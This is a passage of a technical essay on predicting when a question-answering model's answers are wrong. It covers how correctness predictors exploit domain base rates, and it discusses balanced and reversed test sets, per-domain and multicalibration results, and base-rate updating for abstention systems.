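In the average SQuAD mixture, BERT gets 762 of the 4,000 SQuAD questions wrong, so the balanced sample has 762 right and 762 wrong answers from each dataset. In the reversed sample, 39% of the SQuAD answers are right, compared with 81% of the other answers. The table shows how the domain label and the two hypothetical predictors from the second test, which had the same pooled AUROC, score on both samples.

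| Score | Original | Balanced | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the domain, AUROC 0.80 within and between datasets | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Ranks all SQuAD answers first, AUROC 0.70 within datasets | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Domain label only | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.28 |

A predictor whose pooled AUROC falls on the balanced set depends on the base rates, but it may still detect errors. The predictor in the middle row has a within-domain AUROC of 0.70 in all three samples, because random discarding doesn't change how right answers compare with wrong ones inside a dataset. Even an ideal predictor that correctly used the original base rates would lose some pooled AUROC.

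Image researchers have used reversed tests for some time. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) uses Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which certain digits tend to be red and others green. The test images reverse this link, so a classifier that learned to rely on color does badly.

Resampling discards a lot of data. The balanced SQuAD mixture keeps 3,048 of 8,000 answers, and the commonsense set with five errors in 200 would shrink to ten answers. Weighting the answers instead avoids some of this loss, but a handful of errors is still too few for a precise estimate.

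Balancing the SQuAD sample also makes its questions harder than those SQuAD's users would ask, because half of the sample's answers are wrong and wrong answers tend to come from harder questions. Coverage and error rates measured on the sample therefore don't predict those of the deployed system. Random discarding also doesn't imitate an updated base model, which makes different mistakes. An assessor who expects an update should run the predictor on the new model's answers as soon as they are available.

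Balancing by dataset does not remove confounds within a dataset. An even mixture of the algebra and anatomy questions is already 51% correct, so balancing it as one domain changes almost nothing, and a predictor could still score well by recognizing the subject.

### Training without the base rates

Developers can apply the same resampling to the predictor's training data. If half the answers in every domain are right, the domain alone no longer helps the predictor guess whether an answer is right. In the original SQuAD experiment, balancing would have kept about 1,850 of the 3,200 training answers. Weighting each answer by the inverse of its outcome's frequency in its domain has a similar effect and keeps all the answers.

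The predictor can still use the domain to interpret other features, such as question length. But its scores now assume a base rate of 50%, so the system has to add the log-odds of each domain's current accuracy afterwards. The answer from the opening example would score 0.74 on this scale. Adding the log-odds for an accuracy of 45%, 18% or 80% changes the score to 0.70, 0.39 or 0.92.

Balancing is already common practice. For instance, *HACK* (2025) trained hallucination probes on 1,000 examples of each label from each dataset. The probes' performance dropped by less than 5% when the training and test prompts differed, but that comparison was between prompts, so it doesn't measure the effect of balancing.

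Another option is to change the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. For each pair of a right and a wrong answer from the same domain, the loss can be log(1 + exp(wrong score − right score)), which is large when the wrong answer scores higher. Adding a constant to all scores in a domain doesn't change this loss, so the predictor can't reduce it by learning each domain's base rate. The loss also uses each error many times, since the 4,000 SQuAD test answers alone would give about 2.5 million pairs.

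The pairwise loss also doesn't push the domains' average scores together. One domain's scores may end up far above another's by accident, so raw scores can't be compared across domains until someone sets each domain's level. Differences within a domain can still confound training, because the two answers in a pair may come from different subjects. Kamath and colleagues trained their calibrator on one answer at a time, so the SQuAD results don't show whether pairwise training would have done better.

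Normalizing the scores by domain is simpler because it needs no retraining. The system subtracts the domain's average score from each score, or replaces each score with its rank among scores from that domain. Both methods keep the ranking within each domain. But the system must know each question's domain and have seen enough questions from it to compute an average or a rank. With ranks, the system shows the same share of answers from every domain, even if the base model is right 80% of the time in one and 40% in another. Normalizing also doesn't improve a predictor that can't rank answers within a domain.

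A more ambitious method penalizes the predictor for internal features that reveal the domain. Developers train a second classifier to identify the domain from those features, and train the predictor to make that classifier fail. When accuracy differs between domains, this penalty also discourages features that are evidence of errors. It would penalize even a perfect error detector, which scores every right answer 1 and every wrong answer 0. In the SQuAD mixture, someone who saw only those scores could guess the dataset correctly 71% of the time by guessing SQuAD whenever the score was 1.

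Balancing the domains first avoids this conflict. So does applying the penalty separately to right answers and to wrong answers, since a perfect detector gives all right answers one score and all wrong answers another. Neither removes cues to subgroups that the domain labels don't distinguish.

There seem to be no published tests of such penalties on correctness predictors, and the evidence from other tasks is mixed. Wald and colleagues compared ordinary training with DeepCORAL, which makes feature statistics similar across domains, and with invariant risk minimization, which aims to learn features that support the same classifier in every domain. For tumor detection at an unseen hospital, DeepCORAL raised accuracy from 66.7% to 72.4%, and invariant risk minimization raised it to 70.9%. These gains are uncertain because the ordinary models' accuracy had a standard deviation of 14.4 points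 over four runs. For classifying land use from satellite images, both methods did slightly worse than ordinary training in the worst unseen region.

### Requiring calibration in every domain

A predictor is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it scores at 0.70 are right. Wald and colleagues propose requiring this in every training domain. In their example, 85% of the patients an illness classifier scores at 0.90 are ill in one hospital, and 95% in another. The score looks calibrated when the hospitals are pooled, but the difference suggests that the classifier relies on something whose relation to illness varies between hospitals.

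For one simple linear model, calibration in more than twice as many domains as there are unstable features provably forces the weights of all those features to zero, provided the domains vary enough. The proof assumes that the positive label is equally common in every domain. The broader framework assumes that the domain affects the label only through the observed features.

Correctness prediction violates both assumptions when base rates differ or datasets use different marking rules. If the base model is right 81% of the time on SQuAD and 39% of the time elsewhere, a predictor calibrated in each domain must give an average score of 0.81 on SQuAD and 0.39 elsewhere. A predictor that uses only the domain can meet this requirement by giving every SQuAD answer 0.81 and every other answer 0.39. Calibration in every domain therefore doesn't show that a predictor detects errors, because it may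 only have memorized base rates.

Wald and colleagues recognize a related problem, which is that a constant score can be perfectly calibrated on one domain. Their training method, CLOvE, combines a penalty for miscalibration in each domain with an ordinary accuracy loss. Fine-tuning the ordinarily trained models with CLOvE raised tumor-detection accuracy at the unseen hospital from 66.7% to 75.8%, and land-use accuracy in the worst unseen region from 32.6% to 44.2%. On Colored MNIST, models with a lower average calibration error across the training domains did better on the reversed test (a correlation of −0.92). None of these tasks involves predicting whether another model's answer is correct.

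Multicalibration extends the same requirement to groups that may overlap, such as medical questions and questions with numerical answers. The usual algorithm finds the combination of group and score level with the largest gap between score and accuracy, accounting for how many answers the gap affects. It moves those scores to the observed accuracy and repeats until the remaining gaps are small.

Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) tested multicalibration directly on language models in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*. They formed groups by clustering similar questions or by asking a language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt. They tested the method on six question sets with four models, using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), where lower is better.

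On MMLU, the Brier score was 0.305 before calibration, 0.228 after pooled calibration and 0.225 after an improved form of multicalibration. On TriviaQA, the scores were 0.280, 0.201 and 0.197. Most of the improvement came from pooled calibration, and on MathQA, using groups gave no further improvement. The basic multicalibration algorithm did worse than pooled calibration because it overfitted small groups.

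Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found larger benefits with Qwen3-8B. They compared topic groups with groups based on the model's written reasoning, such as whether the reasoning expressed uncertainty or considered several plausible answers. The table gives Brier scores on new questions.

| Groups used for calibration | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
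|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pooled calibration) | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Topics and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Topic groups cut the Brier score by 7% to 23% compared with pooled calibration. But on all four sets except PopQA, the reasoning groups did better than topics, and adding topics to the reasoning groups gained almost nothing.

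Topic calibration can miss differences in accuracy within a topic, as an example from MMLU shows. Among computer security answers with topic-calibrated scores between 70% and 80%, the average score was 76% and accuracy was 75%. But accuracy was only 50% when the model's reasoning had considered several plausible answers, compared with 91% for the rest, even though both groups had an average score of about 76%. The example rests on fewer than 100 answers, but the lower Brier scores on all four sets support the same conclusion.

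A model can improve its Brier score without detecting errors, just by recognizing which dataset a question comes from. On the average SQuAD mixture, giving every answer a confidence of 60%, the overall accuracy, produces a Brier score of 0.240. Using each dataset's own accuracy instead lowers the score to 0.196, even though this doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones within a dataset. Assessors should therefore report within-domain AUROC alongside any calibration result.

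### Updating the base rate

When a domain's accuracy changes, the operator can often keep the predictor and update only the base-rate term. The most dependable way to do this is to grade a random sample of recent answers from the domain. If the old base rate is unknown, or the predictor learned it only partly, the operator can add the same constant to all the log-odds, chosen so that the average corrected probability equals the sample's accuracy.

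The sample needs to include answers that the system withheld. In the SQuAD experiment, grading only the answers that the calibrator showed would have put BERT's accuracy on the other datasets at 60% instead of 39%.

A small sample of labelled answers gives only a rough correction. In the domain with 18% accuracy, a sample of 20 could easily contain two right answers or six, which would give the answer from the opening example a corrected probability of 0.24 or 0.55 instead of 0.39. With 200 labelled answers, the estimated accuracy would usually fall between 13% and 23%, and the corrected probability between 0.30 and 0.46.

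Estimating a whole accuracy curve requires even more data. In *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024) tried to choose thresholds that would give 90% accuracy on different mixtures of MMLU subjects. Thresholds chosen using 20 labelled questions from each mixture met the target for 47% of mixtures, compared with 64% for a threshold based on all subjects pooled.

Their own method needed no labels from the new mixture and did better. They trained a language model on 20,000 artificial mixtures of subjects to predict, from 20 unlabelled questions, how accurate the base model, PaLM 2, would be at each confidence level. The resulting thresholds met the target for 85% of mixtures but withheld more correct answers than the pooled threshold. In a similar experiment on natural language inference, the method's success rate was 74% in domains absent from training, compared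 with 63% for the pooled threshold.

An abstention model that relies on recognizing the domain predicts errors from the base model's past accuracy on similar questions. It can adapt to a new mix of users, but it can't detect an update to the base model, because the questions look the same as before. After an update, the developers would have to retrain it on the updated model's results.

Another approach is to estimate the new base rate from the distribution of the scores. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) describes a procedure for this that Saerens and colleagues proposed in 2002. It starts from the old base rate, takes the average score on the new data as the new base rate, corrects all the scores to match, and repeats until the estimate settles.

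Suppose the predictor from the opening example gives only two scores, 0.70 and 0.29. It gave the higher score to 39% of its training answers but gives it to only 28% of answers in the new domain. The average score there is 41%, so the procedure lowers the two scores to 0.66 and 0.26. The new average is 37%, and further rounds lower the estimate to 18%.

The procedure works only if the evidence is as strong as before and the scores were already well calibrated. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) adds that the classifier must be reasonably accurate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) reports that correcting a calibrated classifier in this way outperformed retraining it with new weights, but for ordinary classification, not correctness prediction. The procedure could do harm if the scores measure unfamiliarity. In an unfamiliar but easy domain,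 the scores would fall while accuracy stayed high, so the procedure would estimate a low base rate and lower the scores further.

### The case for keeping domain information

If accuracies are stable, removing domain information makes abstention worse. The hypothetical example from the beginning shows how much worse. The two domains are equally large, and the base model is right 80% of the time in domain A and 40% in domain B. Two thirds of right answers have a favorable feature, as do one third of wrong answers.

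A system that ignores the domain and shows every answer with the favorable feature has a coverage of 53%, and 75% of the answers it shows are right. At the same coverage, a system that also uses the base rates shows all the answers from A and a few favorable ones from B, and 79% of the answers it shows are right. The next table compares the two systems after the base rates change, with coverage held at 53%.

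| Actual accuracy in A and B | Old base rates kept | Domain ignored | Base rates updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 40% | 79% | 75% | 79% |
| 60% and 60% | 61% | 75% | 75% |
| 40% and 80% | 43% | 75% | 79% |

Keeping the old base rates gains about 4 points if nothing changes and loses 32 if the rates are swapped. If those were the only two possibilities, keeping the old rates would be worthwhile if the chance of a swap was below about one in ten. Updated rates are at least as good as either alternative in every row, which is the main argument for separating the base rate from the rest of the predictor.

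The experiments also suggest that domain cues are worth keeping when conditions are stable. Calibrating by topic group improved on pooled calibration in all four question sets that Fedorova and colleagues used, and the SQuAD calibrator did worse without passage length, which may have been partly a domain cue. *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs* (2024) uses multicalibration because pooled calibration can't account for a language model being more confident in some domains than in others.

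B's users would also get very few answers, which may be unfair to them. An operator who wants a minimum level of service in B may prefer a separate threshold there, even if it lowers overall accuracy somewhat.

### Choosing an approach

The choice depends mainly on whether the operator knows which domains the questions will come from and how accurate the base model is in each.

If the operator knows the domains and the model's accuracy in each, and those accuracies are stable, the predictor should keep using domain information. Giving it an explicit domain label, or calibrating each domain separately, is better than leaving it to infer the domain from passage length or vocabulary. To detect large changes in accuracy, the operator can grade 200 random answers per domain at regular intervals, which measures an accuracy of 80% to within about six percentage points.

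If the domains are known but their accuracies are uncertain or likely to change, developers should train on balanced domains or on pairs from the same domain. The system can then add each domain's current base rate as a separate term. After every update to the base model or the marking rule, the operator should mark a new sample before relying on the old threshold, and check that the within-domain AUROC hasn't fallen.

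If the domains are unknown, the operator has no base rate to add. The operator should choose the predictor that ranks answers best in domains left out of its training and does not collapse on a reversed test set. Until the operator has enough marked answers from the new questions to set a threshold, the system should show only its highest-scoring answers or send them to a person to check.

If all questions come from one domain, the operator should choose the predictor by its AUROC within that domain and use the base rate only to set the threshold.
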